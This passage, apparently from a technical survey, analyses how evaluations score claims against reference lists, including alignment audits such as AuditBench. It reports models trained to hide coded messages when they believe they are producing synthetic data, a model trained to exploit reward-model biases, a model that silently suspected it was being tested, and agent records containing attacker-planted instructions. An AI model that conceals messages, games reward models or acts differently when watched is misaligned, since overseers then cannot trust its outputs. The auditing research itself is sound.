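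The definition of a duplicate seems to matter more than the model that applies it. When Jiang and colleagues tried three implication models on ordinary biographies, the scores correlated at 0.98 or higher. Human assessors in TREC 2004 were also fairly consistent when judging which list items were correct and distinct. Fifteen pairs of entries contained identical lists, and the average scores within a pair never differed by more than 0.006. But most of those items were names, which are easier to compare than descriptions of a model's behaviour.

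When only recall is reported, duplicates and unlisted discoveries don't affect the score, but neither do wrong guesses. Suppose an auditor who has learned nothing about a model submits ten specific guesses, each with a 10% chance of describing the planted behaviour. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A strict judge, like the one Sheshadri and colleagues use, makes each guess less likely to succeed, but the auditor can still add guesses up to the list's limit without lowering the score.

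## Partial matches and judge errors

The calculations so far have treated the match matrix as correct. But each cell is a language model's verdict, which can be wrong or, as with p2–r1, debatable.

### Four kinds of near match

Two claims can nearly match in four ways. The table compares r1, "the model agrees with users' wrong medical claims", with four possible answer claims. Here, r1 means that the model sometimes does this.

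| Kind of near match | Answer claim | Does it imply r1? | Does r1 imply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | "it agrees when a user gives a wrong dosage" (p2) | Yes | No |
| Broader | "it sometimes agrees with false statements" | No | Yes |
| Overlapping | "it agrees with false claims from people who say they are experts" | No | No |
| Same topic, different content | "it refuses to answer medical questions" | No | No |

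Two claims overlap if the same evidence can support both. For example, a conversation in which the model accepts a doctor's wrong dosage is evidence for r1 and for the claim about experts, but not for the claim about refusals.

Precision and recall depend on opposite implications. An answer claim covers r1 if it implies r1, so the narrower claim should count towards recall and the broader one shouldn't. An answer claim counts towards precision if the reference claims imply it. If r1 is true, so is the broader claim, but the narrower one may not be, because a model could accept wrong diagnoses and still correct wrong dosages. A single verdict per pair can't record this difference, so a judge that accepts both claims gives a vague report too much recall, and a judge that rejects both gives a specific report too little.

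### Why granularity makes judges disagree

When the answer and the reference list have the same granularity, most pairs of claims are either paraphrases or clearly different. When their granularity differs, many pairs contain one claim that is broader than the other, and the judge has to decide whether the two are close enough to match. If the instructions don't settle this, each judge applies its own standard.

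This problem arises even with mathematical statements. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched statements from research papers with statements in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A language model labelled each pair exact (the same result), inexact (for example, a generalisation or a special case) or wrong. An expert graded ten pairs that the first judge, Opus 4.8, had accepted, and found its labels too generous on five.

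In two of those five pairs, one result was a special case of the other. For example, a Lean statement covered only commutative rings, while the paper's also covered noncommutative ones. Two other pairs looked alike but used different definitions, and in the fifth, the paper stated a known theorem with two exponents swapped.

Kurgan and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4 because it was stricter, but on the same ten pairs it gave the expert's label only three times, compared with four for Opus. On ten new pairs it gave the expert's label eight times, or nine if exact and inexact both count as a match. These samples are too small to establish which judge is better, but the choice of judge made a large difference to the results. Out of about 100,800 candidate pairs, GPT-5.4 accepted 48% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 61%. When GPT-5.4 judged 500 pairs a second time, 6.8% of its verdicts changed, but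 random changes go in both directions and largely cancel out in the total, so the 13-point gap mostly reflects the judges' different standards.

Most of the accepted pairs were partial matches. Among the 34,075 pairs with a text similarity of at least 0.85, GPT-5.4 labelled 10% as exact matches and another 57% as inexact. The match rate is therefore 10% or 68%, depending on whether inexact matches count.

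Judges also differ in strictness when the criteria are explicit. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a physiology question that required answers to name the hormone motilin and mention a particular cycle of gut contractions. Two judges penalised an incomplete explanation to different degrees. The training runs excluded about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and in 99.6% of the excluded answers, GPT-4o-mini had rated the answer higher than DeepSeek had.

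A lenient judge doesn't necessarily raise every score by the same amount. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had two judges check reports from three AI research systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts and ranked the systems in the same order. But Gemini 3 Flash scored OpenAI's system 0.151 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did (0.771 vs. 0.620), and Grok's only 0.039 higher (0.618 vs. 0.579), so subtracting a constant for leniency would not make the two judges' scores comparable.

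### Yes or no, half credit or a similarity score

An evaluator can label every near match yes or no, add a middle label worth one half, or use a similarity score between 0 and 1. In the audit example, suppose p2–r1 is the only partial match. Under unrestricted pairing, F1 is 0.60 if the partial match is ignored, 0.68 if it adds half a matched claim to precision, and 0.75 if it counts in full. Under one-to-one pairing, F1 is 0.50 in all three cases because r1 is already matched to p1.

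The best-known evidence against a "partially satisfied" label comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, and language models judged whether reports from three systems satisfied each criterion (1 point), partially satisfied it (0.5) or did not satisfy it (0). The models' agreement with human experts, measured as the average F1 over the labels, was 0.53 to 0.57. When Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.76, and the three systems ranked in the same order as before. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing better between reports.

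Some of that gain arises because merging two labels removes every disagreement between them, and because the two figures average over different numbers of labels. Suppose a judge always recognises satisfied criteria but chooses at random, with equal probability, between the other two labels, which the experts use equally often. Its three-way score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67, and merging those two labels raises it to 1 without changing the judge's original verdicts. The result supports reporting yes-or-no scores, but it doesn't show that judges make better decisions when they have only two options.

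Tu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the same 247 pairs as aligned, partial or unrelated. Each pair consisted of an auditing model's finding and a known benchmark error. Merging "aligned" and "partial" raised raw agreement between judges from 79–88% to 84–92%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose only from 0.67–0.81 to 0.69–0.83. With chance agreement corrected for, the "partial" label accounted for little of the judges' disagreement in this study.

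The number of errors found depended on the judge when only exact matches counted. The three judges found exact matches for 20, 19 and 17 of the 24 known errors, but partial-or-better matches for 23, 24 and 23. The second set of figures varies less partly because it is close to the maximum. Each known error had about ten pairs, and one partial match was enough to count it as found. The prompt also told the judge to choose "partial" whenever it was unsure between that and "unrelated". Tu and colleagues checked every exact match behind their main result by hand and found none wrong, but this check can't reveal matches that the judge missed.

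The credit given for partial matches also affects which auditing model scores highest. The table shows each model's recall on the 24 known errors, with half credit calculated as the mean of the other two scores.

| Auditing model | Findings reported | Exact only | Half credit for partial | Full credit for partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 66 | 54.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 50.0% | 68.8% | 87.5% |
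| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 45.8% | 70.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 33.3% | 45.8% | 58.3% |

Giving half credit for partial matches reverses the order of the top three. Their exact scores are one error apart, so none is clearly the best. But Gemini 3.0 Flash was also the judge, and it reported the most findings, which gave it the most chances for a partial match.

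Half credit can reward vagueness too. Suppose an auditor makes four claims, each a broader version of one reference claim, such as "the model has a commercial bias" for r4. With half credit and one-to-one pairing, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50, the same as for the original report, which identified specific behaviours. If the evaluator judges implication in each direction separately, precision is 1 because the reference list implies all four claims, but recall and F1 are 0 because none of them implies a reference claim.

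Finer scales make exact agreement rarer. On the four graded criteria in one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the judge matched the reference rating exactly 38% to 58% of the time and came within one step of it 85% to 93% of the time. On the only yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, it was right 87% of the time. The graded criteria included helpfulness and naturalness, so the difference may come from what was being judged rather than the scale.

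Similarity scores are hard to interpret as credit, because a similarity of 0.65 doesn't mean that two claims share 65% of their content. In Kurgan and colleagues' data, the judge accepted 96% of pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95, 62% of those between 0.85 and 0.90, 23% of those between 0.7 and 0.8, and 2% of those between 0.6 and 0.7. If similarity were used directly as credit, a pair at 0.65 would get 0.65 points despite having about a 2% chance of being a match. An evaluator who wants graded credit could use human-labelled pairs to convert each similarity into a probability of a match.

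### Bundled criteria

Some partial matches arise because the reference claim is compound. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating scoring criteria, gives the example "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters". An answer that includes the alphabet but not the number fails the whole criterion, so the guidelines recommend splitting such criteria, except when the details are useless without each other, such as a building's longitude and latitude.

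*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) proposes a test of how bundling affects the grading of medical criteria. The test splits a criterion worth *P* points into *N* parts worth *P*/*N* each, and the same judge grades the same answers again. Splitting should raise scores on criteria whose parts are joined by "and", because answers can now earn partial credit, and lower scores on criteria whose parts are joined by "or", because meeting one part no longer earns all the points. Testing both kinds helps rule out the possibility that the judge simply became more lenient, which would raise scores on both.

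Bundled criteria can also look better than separate ones. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model merge some of the criteria in each of 60 expert-written sets. The criteria's average relevance to the task, as rated by another model, rose by 1.5 standard deviations, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. Revising a reference list to maximise average relevance would therefore produce more compound claims.

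### How false acceptances add up

A small error rate per pair can become a large error rate per claim, because the judge compares each answer claim with the whole reference list. Let *e* be the probability that the judge wrongly accepts a pair, and assume that its errors are independent. A false answer claim should match none of the *m* reference claims. The judge correctly rejects each pair with probability 1 − *e*, and rejects all *m* with probability (1 − *e*)^*m*. Under unrestricted pairing, a single acceptance is enough for credit, so

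probability that a false claim gets credit = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*m*

| Error rate per pair | 4 reference claims | 10 reference claims | 20 reference claims | 50 reference claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 8% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

With an error rate *e* of 2% and 20 reference claims, a report containing only false claims has an expected precision of 0.33. Recall is also inflated, because the judge wrongly marks each reference claim as covered with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n* when the report makes *n* false claims. With 60 false claims, expected recall is 0.70.

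False rejections don't accumulate this way, because a true claim with one correct partner loses credit only when the judge rejects that pair, however long the list is. A longer reference list therefore requires a stricter judge. To keep the chance of crediting a false claim below 5% with 20 reference claims, *e* must be below 0.26%. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the judge would have to assess about 1,170 non-matching pairs without a false acceptance.

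Published agreement rates give only a rough idea of how large *e* might be. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that repeated verdicts on the same criterion agreed about 95% of the time. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no items. These figures combine false acceptances with false rejections, and they come from criteria written for the question being answered. Many pairs in a match matrix are much easier to judge, such as p4 (errors in code) and r4 (brand promotion). The average error rate could therefore be well below 2%, but the rate for near matches is probably higher.

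The independence assumption is also unrealistic. If the judge either accepts all 20 pairs for a false claim or rejects them all, the probability of credit is *e*, or 2%. If it never makes more than one error on the same claim, the probability is 20 × 2% = 40%. Every other form of dependence gives a probability between these two.

Vague claims are a likely source of dependence. Suppose one false claim in ten is so vague that the judge accepts each pair with probability 0.2, and the judge makes no errors on the other nine. The average error rate per pair is still 2%. Only 10% of false claims now get credit, but the vague ones get it 99% of the time. The evaluation makes fewer mistakes but gives auditors a strong reason to be vague.

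Majority voting helps if the errors are random. With three independent verdicts per pair, each wrong 2% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and the chance of matching a false claim to at least one of 20 reference claims falls from 33% to 2.3%. But a judge that regularly accepts vague claims will mostly make the same mistake in all three verdicts. Adding another judge helps only if it doesn't share that tendency.

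One-to-one pairing limits how much false matches can inflate the score, because a false claim adds to the score only if it can be paired without leaving another claim unpaired. If true claims already cover 15 of the 20 reference claims and match nothing else, an additional false claim can earn credit only from the remaining five, and its chance of doing so falls from 33% to 10%. If an auditor has found nothing, all 20 reference claims are free, so a single false claim still has a 33% chance.

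One-to-one pairing does limit how much a long list of false claims can gain. The report with 60 false claims has an F1 of about 0.45 under unrestricted pairing. Under one-to-one pairing, it can't get credit for more claims than the number of covered reference claims, which averages 14 here, so its expected F1 is at most about 0.35.

Asking for many verdicts in one call can introduce a shared bias. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about whether texts followed their instructions. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.464 when each question had its own call and 0.167 when one call contained them all. The verdicts from the combined calls were heavily skewed towards "yes". Separate calls also did better in most comparisons on essay scoring, but by a smaller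 margin. GPT-4o is an old model, so the effect may be smaller in newer ones. An evaluator who shows the judge the whole reference list at once should still measure the judge's error rate in that format.

### Clearer instructions and human agreement

If judges disagree because their instructions are ambiguous, clarifying the instructions should help. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested this with five judge models from three companies (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026). They divided existing scoring instructions into clauses and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. A language model then rewrote these clauses without seeing any human ratings. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random.

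On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting the other clauses left it at 0.572. The judges' rank correlation with the experts fell by 0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), which is not a detectable change. On a set of medical conversations and a set of ordinary dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim set in advance. The medical test was weak because the rewritten clauses affected only 15% of the items.

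Han and Kim explain that a rewrite can lead all the judges to read an ambiguous clause the same way, even if the human raters read it differently. They suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to resolve them. In the audit example, an evaluator could rewrite the instructions so that every judge accepts p2 as a match for r1, but someone would still have to decide whether one wrong dosage is enough to show the wider behaviour.

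The kind of rewriting matters too. In Sharma and colleagues' study, adding short examples to the criteria raised yes-or-no agreement with human experts by 1 to 3 points, while having a language model expand the criteria with extra qualifications and examples lowered it by 19 to 22 points. Han and Kim's plain rewrite of the full instructions, which was not allowed to add requirements, had no detectable effect on agreement with humans.

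Some errors occur even when the judge understands the criterion. One of Han and Kim's medical criteria is met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer consisting entirely of such questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Reference claims about what a model does *not* do carry the same risk. An evaluator can find these contradictions only if the judge gives a reason with each verdict.

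## Scoring rules in current safety and reasoning evaluations

Most published evaluations skip at least one of three steps, often for good reasons: splitting both texts into claims, judging every pair, and then applying a pairing rule. Which steps they skip affects which errors can enter the score.

### Alignment auditing

Each model in AuditBench has one planted behaviour, so the reference list has a single entry. Sheshadri and colleagues let an auditing agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate a model until it has written 25,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges the agent's final predictions together as a success or failure. The researchers repeat the audit 16 times for each model and set of tools and report the share of successful runs. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best set of tools raised this to 58.0%.

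This success rate is recall for a reference list of one claim. Sheshadri and colleagues don't name a pairing rule, but one match is enough, so repeating a correct prediction doesn't raise the score. Wrong predictions aren't penalized. The agent is instructed to finish close to the limit of ten predictions if the evidence allows, and to keep candidates it is unsure about.

F1 would be a poor substitute. An agent that followed these instructions and got one prediction in ten right would have a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18. Some of the other nine predictions could also be true, because the base model has faults of its own that Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove. But the success rate can rise without better evidence if a tool leads the agent to submit nine predictions instead of four, since the agent then has more chances to be right.

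The planted behaviours also differ in how many parts they have. One model flatters the user. Another hides coded messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is generating synthetic data. The agent's instructions require it to name both the behaviour and its trigger to get credit, but the judge's instructions don't repeat this. If the judge requires every part, compound behaviours will look harder to discover than simple ones, even if auditors notice both equally often. Comparing tools on the same set of behaviours is therefore safer than comparing behaviours with each other.

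Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the output of some tools directly, using a more lenient judge that accepts output pointing towards the right subject if further investigation would probably uncover the behaviour. They found that tools whose output scored well often failed to help the agent. Some of this gap may come from the change of standard, since a useful hint can pass the lenient test without leading to a prediction that passes the strict one. But agents also used the tools badly, and in two thirds of the runs that offered a text-completion tool, they never called it.

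Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, scored audits of a single model at two levels of detail. The model's developers had trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit 47 of them. The main measure was whether an audit report identified the root cause, the model's knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers also counted how many individual behaviours each report identified.

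A tool that describes the model's internal states in words helped agents find the root cause in most of the set-ups, but it didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. The tool's apparent usefulness therefore depends on whether the reference is one general claim (the root cause) or a list of specific ones (the behaviours). The description of the audit gives no rule for matching the behaviours agents reported to those in the reference when counting them.

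An earlier version of the root-cause judge gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internal states instead of its training data. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and revised the judge's instructions until its grades matched theirs, then kept the instructions fixed. Because the researchers fitted the instructions to these reports, the judge's agreement on them is weak evidence that it grades new reports accurately.

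### Risks in records of agents' actions

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could recognise danger in what an AI agent had already done. It gave 11 models 569 records of agents doing tasks such as handling email or controlling household devices. Each model first wrote an analysis of each record and then labelled it safe or unsafe. Human annotators had supplied the correct label and a description of the risk.

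Yuan and colleagues have GPT-4 compare the whole analysis with the whole description and score how well the analysis identifies the risk, then convert the score to a 0–100 scale. They don't split either text into claims, so there are no claims to match. They score the safe and unsafe labels separately, using F1.

GPT-4 scores only the analyses of unsafe records, so a model doesn't lose points for inventing a risk in a safe record. On records where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent, Llama 2 7B had the second-highest score for identifying risks, 86.75, but it recognised only 7.5% of the safe records in that group as safe. On 50 unsafe records, GPT-4's scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human annotators, but this check doesn't cover false alarms either.

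A program could also get a fairly high F1 for labels by labelling every record unsafe. About 300 of the 569 records are unsafe, so its precision would be 0.53, its recall 1 and its F1 0.69. Of the 11 models, only GPT-4o did better, at 0.74, and the next best scored 0.61. Yuan and colleagues compare the models with random labelling, which scores 0.51, and this comparison makes the models look better than they were.

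Those models are long out of date, and more recent evaluations differ in both task and scoring. The agents in AuditBench gather their own evidence instead of reading a finished record, and Tu and colleagues compare each reported finding with each known error instead of grading a whole analysis. Petri, an auditing tool from 2025, holds its own conversations with a model and rates how concerning and bizarre they are. Petri doesn't need a reference description to give these ratings, but they don't test whether a written report identifies the right risk.

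### Differences between two models

A new version of a model may behave differently from the old one in ways that nobody has listed. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) test each claim on new data instead of comparing it with a reference list. Each claim is a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more than model B".

They compared two ways of generating hypotheses from the models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model describes the differences between each pair of responses, a program groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group as one hypothesis, so the grouping determines the granularity of the hypotheses. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, to find those that appear more often in one model's responses.

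A judge then tests each hypothesis on *n* = 500 new prompts. For each pair of responses, its verdict *J* is 1 if the behaviour is stronger in the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it is stronger in the other model, and 0 if the behaviour doesn't distinguish the two. Then

frequency = number of pairs with *J* ≠ 0 / *n*

accuracy = number of pairs with *J* = 1 / number of pairs with *J* ≠ 0

Earlier work combined the two into a single score. If that score is the share of pairs with *J* = 1 minus the share with *J* = −1, it equals

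frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears in 4% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.04, the same as one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 52% of the time. An auditor would want to know about the first behaviour because it is a reliable difference, though a rare one, while the second barely distinguishes the models.

Kempf and colleagues found a rare difference in a model trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. That frequency corresponds to only 17 pairs, so with 95% confidence the true accuracy is at least 84%.

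Testing hypotheses this way removes the penalty for true discoveries that a reference list omits. In the audit example, researchers could test p4, the accusation about errors in code, by comparing the model's code with that of the model it was trained from. They would need enough programming prompts to test p4, and enough prompts from users who claim to be doctors to test p3. They would not need a pairing rule because they would test each hypothesis separately.

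Granularity still affects the scores, since a broader hypothesis usually applies to more responses. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of a Gemini model, one method reported that the newer version used more tables, and another reported that it used more of the characters that draw tables. Three language models rated the first hypothesis 3.0 and the second 1.33 on a five-point scale of abstraction. The scoring also doesn't penalise repetition, so a method that reports an accurate hypothesis five times raises the average accuracy of its list.

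Frequency and accuracy can't show which differences a method missed. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, who had trained it to assume that its user is female. Neither method found this assumption, but both returned true hypotheses about side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. One hypothesis, about factual errors, had an accuracy of 72% and a frequency of 26.5%. The failure is known only because the model was deliberately trained to make the assumption. The model never stated the assumption in its responses to the test prompts, so generating more hypotheses from the same responses probably wouldn't have helped.

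Comparing methods reveals some of the differences that individual methods miss. For the model trained on financial advice, only the method that grouped notes reported that the answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. An evaluator could pool the confirmed differences from several methods into a reference list, but recall against that list would not account for differences that all the methods missed. Tu and colleagues give a similar warning about one of their lists, which consists of 12 errors that their own auditing process found.

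### Text explanations of a model's activations

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder has a verbalizer, which describes an activation in prose, and a reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate recovery but doesn't directly reward true statements. For example, a description might name a king when the text is about a historical dynasty but never mentions him.

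Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, check explanations against the text that the model was reading. A judge splits each explanation into distinct atomic claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or unsupported. It compares every claim with the whole source text, so there is no pairing rule. They report two measures:

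assertion risk = contradicted and unsupported claims / all claims assessed

token coverage = tokens in those claims / all tokens in the explanation

Assertion risk is 1 minus precision, and it depends on how the judge splits the text into claims. If an explanation makes two true claims and two false ones, the risk is 0.50, but splitting each false claim in two raises it to 0.67. Token coverage stays the same because it counts each token once, but it gives more weight to false claims that take more words.

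The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking. An autoencoder that Anthropic released for Gemma 3 27B had an assertion risk of 76.3%, while two that Lek and colleagues trained, one each for Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, had risks of 77.8% and 81.3%. The order is reversed for token coverage, which was 55.4%, 44.2% and 41.5%, respectively.

Neither measure penalises omissions, so a vague explanation could do well on both. Lek and colleagues therefore also test how much a reader can learn from the explanation alone. Suppose the source says that Alice lent Bob a book, and a similar text says that Bob lent Alice one. A language model has to say who lent the book, first with the explanation of the right text and then with the explanation of the other. The score is

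log (probability of the right answer with the right explanation / its probability with the other explanation)

An explanation that mentions only that somebody lent a book scores 0. However, a high score can also mean the other explanation was very misleading, and this accounted for most of the scores late in training. The right explanation raised the reader's typical probability of a correct answer from 0.5, which was chance with no explanation, to between about 0.68 and 0.82.

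For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of the assessed claims in the explanations were contradicted or unsupported. But a reader with only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. The explanations conveyed the general subject well but got most of the details wrong, and a single score combining usefulness and precision would not show that difference.

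The judge rightly doesn't assess claims about future text or the model's hidden computation, because the source text can't confirm or refute them. But these include the claims that matter most to an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used explanations as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to rhyme with "rabbit" and that it sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Assertion risk can't replace the other methods they used to check these conclusions, such as altering the activations and making the tests more realistic.

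Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tests claims against the activation instead of the source text. A language model picks out specific claims in an explanation and replaces one at a time with a false alternative. If *z* is the explanation and *r* is the quality of the reconstruction, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, then

grounding of a claim = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with that claim changed)

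A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. Dingeto tested 1,517 claims from an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. The explanations had an average reconstruction quality of 0.84, but only 4.2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Paraphrasing the explanations kept 89% of the reconstruction quality, while masking their content words kept only 4%, so the reconstructor seems to rely on their gist.

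These shares are lower bounds. In a control test, Dingeto's method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it were equally insensitive to specific claims, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%, which is still low. Repetition may be one cause, because if an explanation mentions a fact three times, changing one mention leaves two others for the reconstructor to use. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", they rewrote every related word in the explanation.

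The test also depends on edits that change only the intended claim. One language model produced such edits 68.4% of the time, and another 99.3%. Most of the faulty edits also rewrote nearby text, which made claims look grounded about seven times as often. Dingeto used the second model and discarded invalid edits.

A grounded claim can still be false. Dingeto also trained autoencoders on artificial stories with known facts. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the explanation put Mia at a market with a mirror. The explanation's reconstruction quality was still 0.94. Changing "Mia" lowered this by 0.01, while changing "market" lowered it by 0.10 and "mirror" by 0.11. The verbalizer and reconstructor had learned a private code in which false words carried information, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the words are true.

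### Health criteria at several levels of detail

OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers in conversations about health, including whether they refer people to emergency care when necessary. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion describes one specific expectation and carries positive or negative points. A grader marks it as met or not met, and

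score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

In HealthBench, physicians have already split the reference into criteria, and the judge checks the whole answer against one criterion at a time. None of these descriptions includes a pairing rule, but because the judge checks each criterion separately, one sentence can satisfy any number of them. Repeating a correct statement gains nothing because each criterion counts once. As with GAMUT, an error loses no points if no criterion covers it, though HealthBench's negative criteria penalize errors that the physicians anticipated. Longer answers also have more chances to meet criteria.

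When a score adds up points across criteria, minor strengths can make up for a serious failure. Suppose one criterion gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and four others give 5 points each for background information. An answer that covers the background but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 20/30, or 0.67. *ClinConsensus* instead applies a threshold to the number of a case's 30 criteria that the answer covers.

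HealthBench's criteria also exist in coarser versions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compares the criteria for individual questions with 37 criteria that apply to many questions and with five general headings, such as accuracy and completeness. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses the criteria from one of HealthBench's themes into 29 broader criteria.

Dhole and Agichtein tested which version of the criteria best helped language model judges prefer a physician's answer to a deliberately bad one. Judges were most accurate with the question-specific criteria. With the coarser ones, they often marked both answers as meeting a criterion, which produced many ties. But the test favours specific criteria, because Dhole and Agichtein produced the bad answers by telling a model to follow criteria for unrelated questions. Such an answer could easily be clear and well organised but miss the point.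 Comparing two answers that both address the question would be a harder and more realistic test.

### Reasons for rejecting a patent

Patents contain their own numbered "claims", which define what the invention covers. An examiner who finds one of them ambiguous rejects it and explains why. *PEDANTIC* (Knappich, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find the same reasons. The model lists its reasons separately, and each one is an answer claim. Another language model extracts the examiner's reasons from the patent office's letters, and each of those is a reference claim.

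A judge, Gemma 3 27B, compares every model reason with every examiner reason and grades from 1 to 5 whether they identify the same problem. Knappich and colleagues average the five grades, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one, and convert the result to a similarity from 0 to 100. Each reason then takes its best match:

graded precision = average, over model reasons, of the highest similarity to any examiner reason

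graded recall = average, over examiner reasons, of the highest similarity to any model reason

The thresholded versions replace each highest similarity with 1 if it is at least 75, and with 0 otherwise. Pairing is unrestricted, since any number of reasons can share the same best match. The scores count reasons instead of pairs, so precision can't exceed 1.

In the audit example, suppose the similarities are 100 for p1–r1, 50 for p2–r1, 75 for p3–r2 and p3–r3, and 0 for all other pairs. Thresholded precision is 2/4 and recall is 3/4, for an F1 of 0.60. On the 0–100 scale, graded precision is 56, recall is 63 and F1 is 59. Adding six paraphrases of p1 raises thresholded precision to 8/10 and F1 to 0.77 because the method does not discount repeated claims.

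The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 32B as percentages. Knappich and colleagues averaged the scores over patent claims or pooled all the reasons.

| Scoring | Averaging | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | Over patent claims | 14.6 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| Graded | Over reasons | 10.8 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| Thresholded | Over patent claims | 11.2 | 17.9 | 13.8 |
| Thresholded | Over reasons | 7.7 | 35.4 | 12.7 |

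Thresholded recall is 35.4% over reasons but only half that over patent claims. Empty lists could explain the gap, because half of the patent claims are unambiguous and have no examiner reasons, and counting their recall as 0 would roughly halve the average. Graded recall shows no such drop, so the two versions may treat empty lists differently, but the description of the metric doesn't cover this. Each F1 in the table is also computed from the average precision and the average recall, a formula that Opitz and Burst advise against.

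Precision is low partly because every reason the model gives for an unambiguous patent claim counts as wrong. The models also listed reasons they rated as unlikely. Their stated confidence in a reason correlated with its highest similarity (0.43 to 0.51), so dropping low-confidence reasons should raise precision. Some reasons counted as wrong may be correct, because the reference includes only the examiner's first letter and omits any problem raised later.

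In this task, reaching the right verdict and giving the right reasons are separate skills. Qwen 2.5 72B was slightly more accurate than the 32B version at deciding whether a patent claim was ambiguous (55.3% compared with 54.4%), but it found only 25.0% of the examiners' reasons, while the 32B version found 35.4%.

Dhole and Agichtein use the same best-match formulas to compare machine-written criteria with physicians' criteria. They also measure redundancy, the share of pairs of machine-written criteria that are too similar. The padded audit report has seven versions of p1 among its ten claims. If only these seven are too similar to each other, 21 of the report's 45 pairs are redundant, or 47%. Reporting this figure next to precision would expose the padding without changing how the judge matches claims.

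### The evaluations compared

The table covers only scores that depend on a text's content, so it omits the safe/unsafe labels and the accuracy of patent verdicts.

| Evaluation | One answer claim | Who splits the text | Pairing rule | Reported | Exposed to | Avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | A predicted behaviour | The auditing agent | Not stated; any match is enough | Share of successful runs | Free wrong guesses, compound behaviours | Gains from repetition, penalties for unlisted behaviours |
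| Root-cause audit (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | The whole report | Nobody | None for the root cause; not stated for the count of behaviours | Share of reports that find the cause; number of behaviours | A judge fitted to a few reports | Dependence on how finely the report is split |
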